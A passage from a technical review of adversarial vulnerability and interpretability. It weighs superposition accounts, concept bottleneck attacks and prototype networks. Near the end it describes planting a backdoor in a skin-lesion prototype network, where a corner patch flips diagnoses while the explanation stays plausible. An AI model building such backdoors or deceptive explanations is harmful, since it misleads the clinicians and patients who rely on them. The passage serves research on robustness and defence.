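An attacker can activate features in combinations that photographs never produce. Suppose the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2. Changing the target directly moves its reading by 0.2. Changing the other 50 features as well adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0, far more than the subtracted constant can offset. As in the linear classifier of ships and lorries, random changes of the same size would have much less effect, typically moving the reading by √50 × 0.02, or about 0.14. Most of the attack changes features unrelated to the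 target, so it would look meaningless to a person.

The effect is much smaller if the attacker instead has a total ℓ2 budget of 0.2 to spread across all 51 features. The best attack then moves the target by 0.2 × √(1 + 50 × 0.1²), or about 0.245, so interference adds less than a quarter to what a direct change would achieve. In a real network, the attacker also has to change the features through the pixels and may not be able to set each one separately.

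### Toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea that this interference could explain adversarial examples. The toy model compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is one feature's direction. Without superposition, the weights connecting the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they look more like (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …), and the extra nonzero entries let an attacker change the first output through unrelated inputs.

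The model stores more features when each one is rarer in the data. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks with a tenth of the average input's norm, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Part of this match follows from the geometry. Before the ReLU, the squared effect of the best ℓ2 attack on a feature is proportional to the sum of that feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. When the feature directions have length 1, this sum is also the measure of how many features share that feature's dimension, which is 1.5 in the example above.

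Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, but they noted that it could explain a lot about them. Robust models would be less accurate because they would have to store fewer features, and they would be more interpretable for the same reason. Attacks would transfer between networks that arrange their features in similar ways. Unlimited training data might not help, because packing features together would still be the best solution for ordinary inputs.

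Gorton and Lewis tested this idea using 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on data with different levels of sparsity and attacked them by following the gradient from a slightly noisy copy of each input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a sharp dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each feature in such a pair interferes only with its partner, which may be why these models are less vulnerable. The number of features per dimension therefore does not fully determine how vulnerable a model is.

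Gorton and Lewis then trained new models on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Training for robustness thus reduced superposition, just as changing superposition had changed robustness in the earlier experiment. In that earlier experiment, making the data sparser also made the test inputs sparser. They argue that this should have made the models trained on sparser data look more robust, which would hide the link between superposition and vulnerability rather than create it.

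### Predicting the shape of an attack

These toy models reconstruct their inputs and do not predict labels. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a toy classifier instead. Each input contains pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into a few numbers, h = W_e x, and scores each class c as w_c · h. Because a formula determines the correct label, the researchers could check whether an attack had changed that label as well as the network's prediction.

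They proved that the ℓ2 perturbation that most raises the score of a target class t relative to the source class s is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s)

The attacker changes each piece of evidence in proportion to how much it favours the target's score over the source's. For example, suppose three classes share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), and the network uses each class's direction both to store its evidence and to score it. If the attacker wants to turn the first class into the second, the target's direction minus the source's, w_t − w_s, is (−1, 1). The attack lowers the evidence for the first class by 1, raises the evidence for the second by 1, and lowers the evidence for the third by 1.41. The third class changes most, although it is neither the source nor the target. If its direction were (0.71, 0.71), the attack would not change its evidence, even though the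 network would still be storing three classes in two dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, against zero for random directions.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two would agree even without superposition. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and projected gradient descent follows gradients. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly cautions that an attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of vulnerability. Superposition does account for the large changes in the scores of unrelated classes, which would be zero if all the class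 directions were at right angles.

Removing the compression is a better test. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any attack budget the researchers tried, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct label. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7 per cent for two classes to 11.1 per cent for eight. The number of classes alone does not explain the fall, because robust accuracy was 92.0 per cent with five classes in five dimensions but 31.0 per cent with six classes in two dimensions.

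These results are good evidence that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples. The task gives an attacker little else to exploit. The evidence for each class is exactly what defines the label, so the data contain no fragile patterns like those Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

The toy classifier also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. With no correlations, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and 5 per cent of attacks on one worked on another. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33 per cent. Correlations linking all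 the classes in a ring made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. A bottleneck of width 2 forces the directions for the ten classes into a plane, while one of width 10 allows all ten to be at right angles to each other.

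For each successful attack, they measured how the change to the picture moved every class's score. They compared these shifts with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the source and target classes because the attack moves their scores by design. In one example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps.

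The correlation between the two patterns was 0.89 at width 2 and 0.16 at width 10. It describes the structure of successful attacks, not how many attacks succeed. Robust accuracy, which does measure that, hardly changed. All figures below are for attacks at 2/255.

| Bottleneck width | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted pattern | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
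|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use the last column to answer a different objection, that a narrow bottleneck makes a network worse at everything. As the bottleneck widened, accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2 to 77.2 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary images also rose. Accuracy under attack did not rise, so they conclude that a lack of capacity alone does not explain vulnerability.

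The same column weakens the case that superposition is the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. Widening the bottleneck cut the overlap between classes to a fifth of its previous level, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points and fell as a share of ordinary accuracy. Attacks exploited the interference when there was a lot of it, but they still succeeded by other means when there was little. Those means could include exploiting superposition in earlier layers, which the bottleneck does not control.

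Another reason the correlation is high at width 2 is that all ten class scores depend on just two numbers. An attack that changes the source and target scores must therefore also change the others in a fairly predictable way.

Interference can matter even without a deliberate bottleneck. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, tends to make a network use fewer of its dimensions. In vision transformers with 384 dimensions, stronger weight decay meant that 6 dimensions, rather than 29, were enough to capture 95 per cent of the variation, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerabilities. For the reason above, however, a higher correlation alone would not show that the network had become easier to attack.

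One of their results limits the explanation of transfer. Vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly from run to run, with "cat" near "dog". When the researchers instead fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100 per cent, and the classes were roughly evenly spaced in an order that varied between runs. If shared arrangements of classes are the main reason that attacks transfer, attacks on these more accurate networks should transfer poorly, which would be useful to test.

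### Measuring superposition in real networks

No one has reduced superposition throughout a large network, holding everything else fixed, to see whether robust accuracy rises. That would be the ideal way to show that superposition explains the vulnerability of real classifiers. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to vary superposition in a real model, and the bottleneck experiments varied it at only one layer.

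Gorton and Lewis instead varied robustness and looked for a change in superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. Autoencoders limited to the same number of directions per input reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. A layer with fewer features in superposition should be easier to reconstruct, so they inferred that robust training had reduced superposition.

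They acknowledge that reconstruction error is a proxy, but say they know of no other change that could lower it. However, a robust network might confine its activations to fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features within those dimensions overlapped as much as before. By Stevinson and colleagues' reasoning, using fewer dimensions could even increase interference.

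Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder directions were active. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 directions on average, and images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many interfering features, but a weaker, single-step attack activated only 128. An autoencoder may also need more directions to represent any activations unlike those it was trained on, whether or not an attack caused them.

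A different measure gives a less consistent picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each autoencoder direction's share pᵢ of the total activation, and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 4 when four directions have equal shares, but about 1.2 when one has 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer. In toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

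Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise the feature count F as well as lower it, which counts against the idea that robustness requires less superposition. In small networks, it raised F to as much as double when there were two classes and lowered it by up to 60 per cent when there were ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered F by up to half in the early layers and raised it as much as fourfold in the deep ones. This increase was smaller in narrower networks. They propose that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it does not.

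Gorton and Lewis's result could fit this account, because ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is a much harder task for a ResNet-18 than CIFAR-10. The result still counts against the simple hypothesis, since a network can become more robust while storing more features. The added features might overlap in harmless ways, like the opposite pairs in the toy models. If so, the number of features would be a poor guide to vulnerability, and researchers would need to know how the features are arranged.

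Bereska and colleagues advise using their measure only to compare networks analysed in the same way, because the count depends on how the autoencoder was trained. They also do not explain several patterns, including cases where moderate adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it.

In their experiments, robust networks did not always store fewer features, so storing fewer features cannot be the only reason such networks are more interpretable. A unit can also respond to several unrelated things for reasons other than superposition. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, tends to make a network spread each feature over many units, which makes single units harder to interpret. Yet in Bereska and colleagues' experiments on a simple task, dropout lowered the effective number of features by up to half. Less superposition therefore does not necessarily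 make units easier to interpret, which may help to explain why the robust network's units were no easier to predict from real photographs in Zimmermann and colleagues' study.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s was very easy to attack even though it has no hidden layer in which to pack features, so a model can be vulnerable without superposition.

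### Fragile patterns or crowded storage?

The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper responds to "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", but the two accounts are compatible. They differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on how the model stores the feature. The same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and fragile if it overlaps them.

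Superposition explains Nakkiran's attacks more easily than fragile patterns in the data do. The attacks fooled one network but almost never another, which fits superposition because networks can arrange the same features differently. It is harder to explain by superposition how networks trained on attacked pictures with wrong labels learned to classify clean photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. Suppose an attack raises the first network's "cat" score by faintly activating features for wheels and grass. A new network that stored wheels and grass well away from "cat" would learn that they indicate cats, and would then do badly on clean photographs. The explanation works only if both networks have similar overlaps, whereas any network could learn fragile patterns in the data.

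Three kinds of experiment could help to separate the accounts:

- Researchers could keep the data fixed and give the network more room at every layer. If crowding is the main problem, adversarial examples should become rarer. If fragile patterns are, the network should go on using them, because they still improve its accuracy. The transformers with wide bottlenecks behaved in the second way, though only their last layer had gained room.
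- They could keep the network fixed and remove the fragile patterns from the data. A crowded network should remain vulnerable. The "robust" training set of Ilyas and colleagues was an attempt at this, but some fragile patterns remained in it.
- They could train two networks on the same photographs while forcing them to arrange their features differently. Attacks that rely on interference should then stop transferring, while attacks on fragile patterns should still work on both.

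Fragile patterns and superposition may also be causally linked. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. Elimadi used the same toy model of 100 features in 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them robust and 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two sparsest levels, ordinary training dropped none.

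The match is exact, but the design made it likely. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1 with these settings. That is about five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the attacker could erase or invent weak features at will. Losing a weak feature also adds little to the model's loss, because the loss squares each error and a strong feature is 30 times as large. The non-robust training sets showed that a fragile pattern in a photograph can matter a great deal to the label, so a real network would be more likely to keep it. Elimadi describes the set-up as an approximation and suggests testing the idea on real networks with sparse autoencoders.

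### Features with a single meaning

If crowded features make a network vulnerable, a network whose features each have a single meaning should be more robust. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such features, called monosemantic, are much more robust than ordinary ones, but its experiments do not measure robustness to adversarial attacks.

They used ResNet-18 networks trained on unlabelled images and obtained single-meaning features in two ways. The first method trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's output. The second prohibited negative activations during the original training, which tends to make each unit respond to a single class. They then trained a linear classifier on each set of features.

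With correct labels on a 100-class version of ImageNet, the three sets of features had similar accuracy, at 66.8 per cent for the ordinary features, 66.2 for the autoencoder's and 66.7 for the non-negative ones. When the researchers replaced 90 per cent of the training labels with wrong ones, accuracy fell to 34.4, 45.9 and 48.1 per cent respectively. The single-meaning features also did better on test images with random noise, on sketches, and on images with altered textures. In another experiment, a network fine-tuned with non-negative activations on a small number of images fitted its training set less closely and did better on new images.

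Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a sparse version of a common fine-tuning method. Fine-tuning on a sentiment-labelling task raised the model's average harmfulness score from 4.83 to 7.90 with the ordinary method and lowered it to 3.53 with the sparse one. On a dataset of general instructions, the two methods gave almost equal scores, 6.12 and 6.04. These scores measure how well the model keeps its safety training during fine-tuning, not how well it resists someone searching for an input that defeats it.

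None of these tests uses a worst-case attack. Wrong labels affect what a classifier learns, while random noise and style changes alter its inputs but aren't chosen to do the most damage. In the example of 50 overlapping features, random changes typically moved the target by 0.14 and coordinated ones by 1.0, so a network could cope well with random changes and still fail completely under coordinated ones.

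Zhang and colleagues' theory does not extend to attacks either. They compare a single-meaning feature, x₁, with a mixed one, x₁ − x₂, in a task where the label depends on which of the two inputs is larger. The mixed feature separates the classes better when the labels are clean, but the single-meaning feature separates them better when at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. If an attacker can shift each input by 0.2, the single-meaning feature moves by 0.2, about half the gap of 0.41 between its class averages. The mixed feature moves by 0.4, also about half its gap of 0.75. By this rough measure, the single-meaning feature offers almost no extra protection.

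In an exploratory experiment, Stevinson and colleagues took 10,000 adversarial images that fooled a large vision transformer and passed the activations of one layer at a time through a sparse autoencoder before the network continued. At three of the four layers they tried, this restored the correct label for only 1 or 2 per cent of the images. At the last layer it restored 11 per cent, but it also made the network misclassify 14 per cent of the clean images it had got right. They used the autoencoder to study the attacks, not to stop them. The attacks were not designed to get around it, and an adaptive attack would probably shrink the improvement further.

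## Concept bottleneck models under attack

The designers of concept bottleneck models choose a list of named concepts in advance and label the training pictures with them. The models therefore have recognisable features without adversarial training, so any robustness they show can't come from that training. This makes them a fairly direct test of claim (b), that making a model more interpretable makes it more robust.

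### From picture to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first, g, is usually a deep network that takes an image x and returns a score for each concept, from 0 for absent to 1 for present. The second, h, turns those scores into a label and is often a weighted sum. The whole model is h(g(x)).

Suppose a model has to tell hawks from robins using three concepts:

score = 3 × hooked beak + 1 × striped wing − 2 × red breast − 1.5

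A score above zero means "hawk". A hawk with a hooked beak, striped wings and no red breast has the readings 1, 1 and 0, and scores 2.5. If the first stage misses the stripes, the score falls to 1.5 and the label is still "hawk". If it misses the beak instead, the score falls to −0.5 and the label becomes "robin". A false reading of 1 for "red breast" leaves a score of 0.5, so the label is still right, but the explanation wrongly includes a red breast.

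The label can also change without any concept appearing to change. Readings of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45 all round to the correct answers, but they give a score of −0.2. Someone who saw only "yes" or "no" for each concept would see three correct concepts and an incorrect label for the bird.

This design does not protect the first stage. Reducing the image to a few numbers doesn't help if each number still depends on every pixel. In the linear classifier of ships and lorries, small changes to every input added up to a shift of 0.92 in the score. If a detector for striped wings worked the same way, an attacker could move its output almost from one end of the scale to the other.

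Concept bottleneck models are commonly trained either sequentially or jointly. In sequential training, the first stage learns from the concept labels alone, and the second stage then learns to predict the species from the trained first stage's concept readings. In joint training, both stages learn together from a weighted sum of the concept and species losses, so errors in predicting the species also shape the concept readings. A jointly trained "striped wing" unit can therefore pick up other patterns that help predict the species, including fragile ones.

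### Three ways to attack

A label attack alters the image so that the model predicts the wrong species. A concept attack alters the image so that the concept readings are wrong but the predicted species stays the same. A direct edit overwrites the concept readings without changing the image.

In normal use, a user who spots a wrong concept reading can correct it and see whether the label changes. Such direct edits are less of a concern as an attack, because anyone able to overwrite the readings could probably overwrite the label too. An attacker who controls only the image is more realistic.

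### Erasing and inventing concepts

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2023) studies three kinds of concept attack. Erasure removes a concept the model had detected, introduction adds concepts it had not detected, and confounding does both. All three use gradients, as projected gradient descent does, but their objective includes a term meant to keep the predicted label unchanged.

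They tested handwritten digits, knee X-rays, and CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 concepts such as wing colour. They drew 500 test pictures from each dataset and skipped those the model had misclassified or whose concepts it had predicted poorly. For erasure, they attacked each detected concept separately. The table gives their results on CUB. "Overlap" is the number of concepts present both before and after a confounding attack, divided by the number present at either time.

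| Training | Concepts erased | Overlap after confounding | Label error, clean pictures | Concept error, clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 0.20 | 19% | 13% |
| Sequential | 56% | 0.23 | 24% | 7% |
| Joint, with defence | 32% | 0.49 | 27% | 19% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 23% | 0.54 | 28% | 18% |

Introduction attacks added about one false concept for every three the model originally detected, and left more than 90 per cent of the original ones in place. On the X-rays, the attacks erased 62 per cent of concepts in the joint model and 54 per cent in the sequential one. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a false reading for bone spurs, which could lead to needless treatment even though the overall disease grade hasn't changed.

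An ordinary label attack erased only 1 per cent of the bird concepts. But the published procedure stops as soon as the label changes, which may be before many concept readings cross 0.5, as in the hawk example. The result therefore doesn't show that concepts are stable under label attacks.

The erasure rates may overstate what an invisible change could do, because the perturbations may have been large. The perturbation budget for the bird dataset was 0.2. If the budget uses a 0-to-1 pixel scale, that would be 51/255, nearly thirteen times the usual ImageNet budget. The scale is unclear, because the paper keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 but lists budgets of 30 and 10 for the other two datasets.

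Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, and they suggest that joint models learn concepts with spurious links to the label. The erasure results on all three datasets fit this conclusion, but the confounding attack on X-rays moved the sequential model's readings more than the joint model's, by an average of 1.06 compared with 0.57.

Their defence is adversarial training aimed at the concepts. During training, they alter each picture to make the model's concept predictions as wrong as possible, then teach the model to predict the correct concepts from the altered picture. The hybrid version trains only the concept stage for the first half of training and the whole model for the second half. The defence cut erasure by more than half, but it raised the label error on clean bird photographs by seven or eight percentage points. The concepts became more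 stable because of the robust training, not because they had names.

On the X-rays, attacks erased 1 per cent of the defended hybrid model's concepts, and doubling the attack budget left the figure at 1 per cent. The same change raised the success rate against the undefended joint model from 62 to 74 per cent. The hybrid model could be robust, but a success rate that hardly responds to a larger budget can also be a sign of gradient masking. Sinha and colleagues don't report a gradient-free attack, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

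### Accuracy under label attacks

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion using a different measure, the share of pictures that still get the right label under attack. They compared sequential and joint bottlenecks with a standard network that had the same layers, including the narrow one, but was not trained on concept labels. This is a good control because any difference must come from the concept training, not the narrow layer.

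On the bird photographs, the standard network was more accurate than the bottleneck models on clean images and under projected gradient descent with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.0005 to 0.001. At a budget of 0.005, the sequential model was more accurate than the standard network by 10.7 percentage points and the joint model by 9.03. On handwritten digits, with budgets above 0.1, the sequential model was 3.67 points more accurate than the standard network.

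A budget of 0.005 is about 1.3/255, a third of the usual ImageNet budget, so the advantage on photographs appeared under fairly weak attacks. It disappeared when Rasheed and colleagues used adversarial training on all three models, and the standard network then beat the bottlenecks on birds by about 9 per cent. The standard network was also more robust to budgets not used in training and to two other attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. They suggest that a fixed set of concepts leaves a bottleneck less room to adapt.

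They offer a mathematical argument for the bottleneck's advantage, but it assumes what it is meant to prove, that concept training removes sensitivity. They measure vulnerability by the size of the gradient of the model's output with respect to the picture. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of the gradient of the concepts with respect to the picture and the gradient of the label with respect to the concepts. They reason that this product must be smaller than in a standard network because the concept stage discards irrelevant variation. But the chain rule doesn't limit the size of either factor, and a concept detector can be extremely sensitive to pixels. Their standard network also has two stages, so its gradient can be split in the same way.

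The measured advantage could also come from a weak attack. Many bottlenecks pass their concept readings through a function that squashes them between 0 and 1. This function is almost flat near either end, so readings there give the attack little gradient to follow. Rasheed and colleagues used only projected gradient descent on the models without adversarial training, so their results can't rule this out. AutoAttack, or an attack aimed at the concept readings before the squashing, would be a better test.

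Adding concepts to the digit models did not steadily improve their accuracy under attack either. The joint model's accuracy started close to the standard network's, rose above the sequential model's with four extra concepts, and then fluctuated as the researchers added more. The sequential model remained more accurate than the standard network throughout.

The two papers are less contradictory than their conclusions suggest. Sinha and colleagues never compared a bottleneck with a standard network, which has no named concepts to erase, so their results can't show that bottlenecks are more fragile than other networks. Rasheed and colleagues did not report what happened to the concepts when an attack failed to change the label. The nominal attack budgets on bird images also differed by a factor of forty. Both results could easily hold for the same model. Its label could withstand a weak attack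 slightly better than a standard network's, while a stronger attack scrambles the concepts it predicts.

### A reconciliation using generated pictures

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, argue that the disagreement comes from mixing up different kinds of robustness. To separate them, they used image generators that turn a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture through a layer of named concepts. They either added noise to the latent code, which they call a geometric change, or reversed some of the concepts, which they call a semantic change. Two classifiers then labelled the resulting picture.

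The two classifiers were a standard ResNet-50 and a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which adds a concept layer to an existing network, here the same ResNet-50. The researchers kept only generated pictures on which the two classifiers agreed and counted how often each classifier's label changed. For the birds, they used 15 concepts and repeated the count on five random samples of 200 pictures.

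| Change to the generated bird | Standard network: labels changed | Bottleneck: labels changed | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise, size 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept reversed | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 5 concepts reversed | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts reversed | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

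The bottleneck's label changed more often at all nine strengths the researchers tested, including three not in the table. All nine differences initially had p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Because making more comparisons makes it more likely that some will fall below the threshold by chance, the researchers applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. After the correction, only the difference for five reversed concepts had a p-value below 0.05.

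Even that result is uncertain, because the test assumes independent samples, but the five samples came from the same pool and could share pictures. The true p-values are probably higher. A difference of two or three percentage points would also matter little in practice when both models change their labels on nearly 80 per cent of pictures.

The other dataset, RIVAL-10, has 18 concepts and ten easily distinguished classes like those in CIFAR-10. Neither model changed its label on more than 0.1 per cent of pictures under any latent noise. When ten concepts were reversed, the standard network changed its label on 6.2 per cent of pictures and the bottleneck on 6.1 per cent.

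Zhang and colleagues also used randomised smoothing to certify how much change each model could tolerate. On the bird pictures, with a medium level of latent noise, the standard network had a slightly larger average certified distance (0.103 compared with 0.092) and higher smoothed accuracy (81.7 compared with 77.2 per cent). For reversed concepts, the average certificate on the bird pictures was at most 0.009 of a concept for either model, so almost no picture had a guarantee against even one reversal.

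These results lean slightly against the bottleneck, but the paper also concludes that bottlenecks improve robustness to geometric attacks and reduce it against concept attacks. That conclusion rests on a separate experiment with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. When the attack changed the latent code at a strength of 0.03, the bottleneck kept 23.5 per cent accuracy and the standard network 8 per cent. When it changed the generator's concepts instead, the bottleneck kept 41 per cent and the standard network 44 per cent. At a strength of 0.01, the bottleneck was 8 percentage points more accurate than the standard network under the latent-code attack and 11.5 points less accurate under the concept attack.

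The gap of 15.5 points is too large to dismiss, but Zhang and colleagues give no error bars and describe the experiment as a stress test "rather than a head-to-head robustness comparison". The random-noise results and most of the certificates in the same latent space also point the opposite way. A model can be less robust to random changes but more robust to chosen ones, or the attack may have worked less well through the bottleneck's extra layer. A single gradient attack can't distinguish these explanations, so the takeaway is stronger than the evidence for it.

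A more basic problem is that changing the picture may also change its correct label. Reversing five of a bird's 15 concepts might turn a picture of one species into a reasonable picture of another, in which case the classifier should change its answer. Large latent noise could do the same. Zhang and colleagues judged answers against the original label, so their figures measure how much the answers change, and some of those changes may be correct. They did not check whether a person would still give that label.

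They also tested whether the comparison depends on the task by adding ten classes to RIVAL-10 that resemble the original ten. With these classes added, the bottleneck changed its label less often than the standard network under latent noise, for example on 7.4 per cent of pictures against 9.9 per cent at one noise level. They suggest from this that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. However, when they repeated the experiment with DenseNet-161 as the standard network, the bottleneck did worse at every strength of both kinds of change. With ten concepts reversed, it changed its label on 22.2 per cent of pictures, against 14.1 per cent for the standard network. The bottleneck also had no advantage on the bird dataset, where the classes are similar too. The benefit seems to depend on the network at least as much as on the task.

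The distinction between robust labels and robust concepts helps explain why earlier papers disagreed, but the experiments can't settle the disagreement because their methods differ. Sinha and colleagues and Rasheed and colleagues altered the pixels of real photographs and trained the concept stage itself, whereas Zhang and colleagues altered a generator's inputs and added concepts to a frozen network. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't replace tests with pixel attacks. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) covers a further case by assessing interpretability under ordinary image corruptions.

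### Prototypes and probabilistic circuits

Other models with built-in explanations have a similar weakness. A prototype network stores small patches of training pictures and classifies a new picture by how closely its parts match them. Its explanation for the label "hawk" might be that the bird's beak resembles a stored beak. In Zhang and colleagues' bird test, one such network, PixPNet, changed its label more often than a standard ResNet in all four reported settings. Under mild latent noise, for example, PixPNet changed its label on 28.7 per cent of pictures, compared with 24.0 per cent for the ResNet.

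Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed that a prototype network's matches can be meaningless to people. They replaced each bird patch stored in ProtoViT, a prototype network trained to recognise birds, with the patch from a set of car photographs that the network scored as most similar, then retrained only the last layer. The best version identified 85.7 per cent of birds, down from 87.2 per cent. In another version, the explanation for one bird matched its eye to a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

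Accuracy fell more in the smallest of the three networks Baniecki and Biecek tried, from 84.5 to 77.8 per cent. The result for the larger ones suggests that a prototype network's accuracy depends on an internal measure of similarity that can differ greatly from a person's. With bird patches, the explanations look sensible partly because every patch shows a bird, an effect Baniecki and Biecek call visual confirmation bias.

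They also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, trained to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. They retrained it so that a small patch in a corner of the picture would reverse the diagnosis while the explanation stayed close to the original, so a person checking the explanation would have had little reason to suspect the patch. In the most successful attack, the patch changed 91 per cent of diagnoses, and accuracy on normal pictures fell only from 87.6 to 87.5 per cent.

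Both attacks require access to the model or its training, so they are a different threat from adversarial examples. They show that an explanation can look plausible, or remain almost unchanged, when the model's answer has a different cause, which matters more for interpretability than for robust accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottleneck models would resist replaced prototypes, since their concepts are trained to match human labels, and that a backdoor would be easier to notice when the user can compare named concepts with the picture. They did not test either prediction. The erasure attacks suggest that noticing a backdoor this way depends on the user checking each concept carefully against the picture.

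A neural probabilistic circuit keeps the concept stage and replaces the second stage with a probabilistic circuit, a structure of sums and products that calculates exact probabilities. A person can follow every step from the concepts to the label. But the circuit doesn't take the picture as input, so an attacker who alters only the picture can affect the label only through the neural network that recognises the concepts. If that network wrongly assigns a high probability to a straight beak, the circuit will use that error to calculate the label. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) studies attackers who know the whole model and want any wrong label, and proposes a more robust version of the circuit.

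### An impossible distance

For direct edits, a natural measure of robustness is the size of the smallest change to the concept readings that alters the label. When the second stage is a weighted sum, this is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, as for any linear classifier. In the hawk example, the score is 2.5 and the weights (3, 1, −2) have a length of about 3.74, so the smallest change is about 0.67.

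Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, proposed a training method called SPECTRA that rewards a larger distance. If δ is the smallest change that alters the label, the method adds this term to the loss:

−log(1 + ‖δ‖²)

The experiments used 15 bird species and 312 concepts. According to the abstract, the method increased the size of the change an attacker needs from 0.46 to over 4,200 and kept accuracy within 2.2 per cent of the original.

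No change to the readings can be that large. Each of the 312 readings lies between 0 and 1, so the largest possible change shifts every reading by 1 and has a length of √312, or about 17.7.

The figure can't mean that no possible edit could change the label, either. The model with a reported distance of 4,249.58 identified 61.6 per cent of the birds, so it must have given different labels to different readings. Replacing one picture's readings with those of a picture the model labelled differently changes the label, and this change is at most 17.7 long. The smallest change for every picture must therefore be 17.7 or less, so the reported figure must measure something else.

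The formula can give impossible distances because it doesn't account for the limits on the readings. Suppose that training shrinks the weights in the hawk example to (0.003, 0.001, −0.002) and replaces the −1.5 with +2.5. The score for the same hawk becomes 2.504, and the formula gives a distance of about 670. The three readings together can move the score by only 0.006, so the model calls every bird a hawk and no concept edit can change its prediction. Sridhar doesn't report the weights, so it is unclear how far this happened in the bird model, but accuracy did fall to 46.0 per cent at the strongest setting, where the reported distance was over 36 million.

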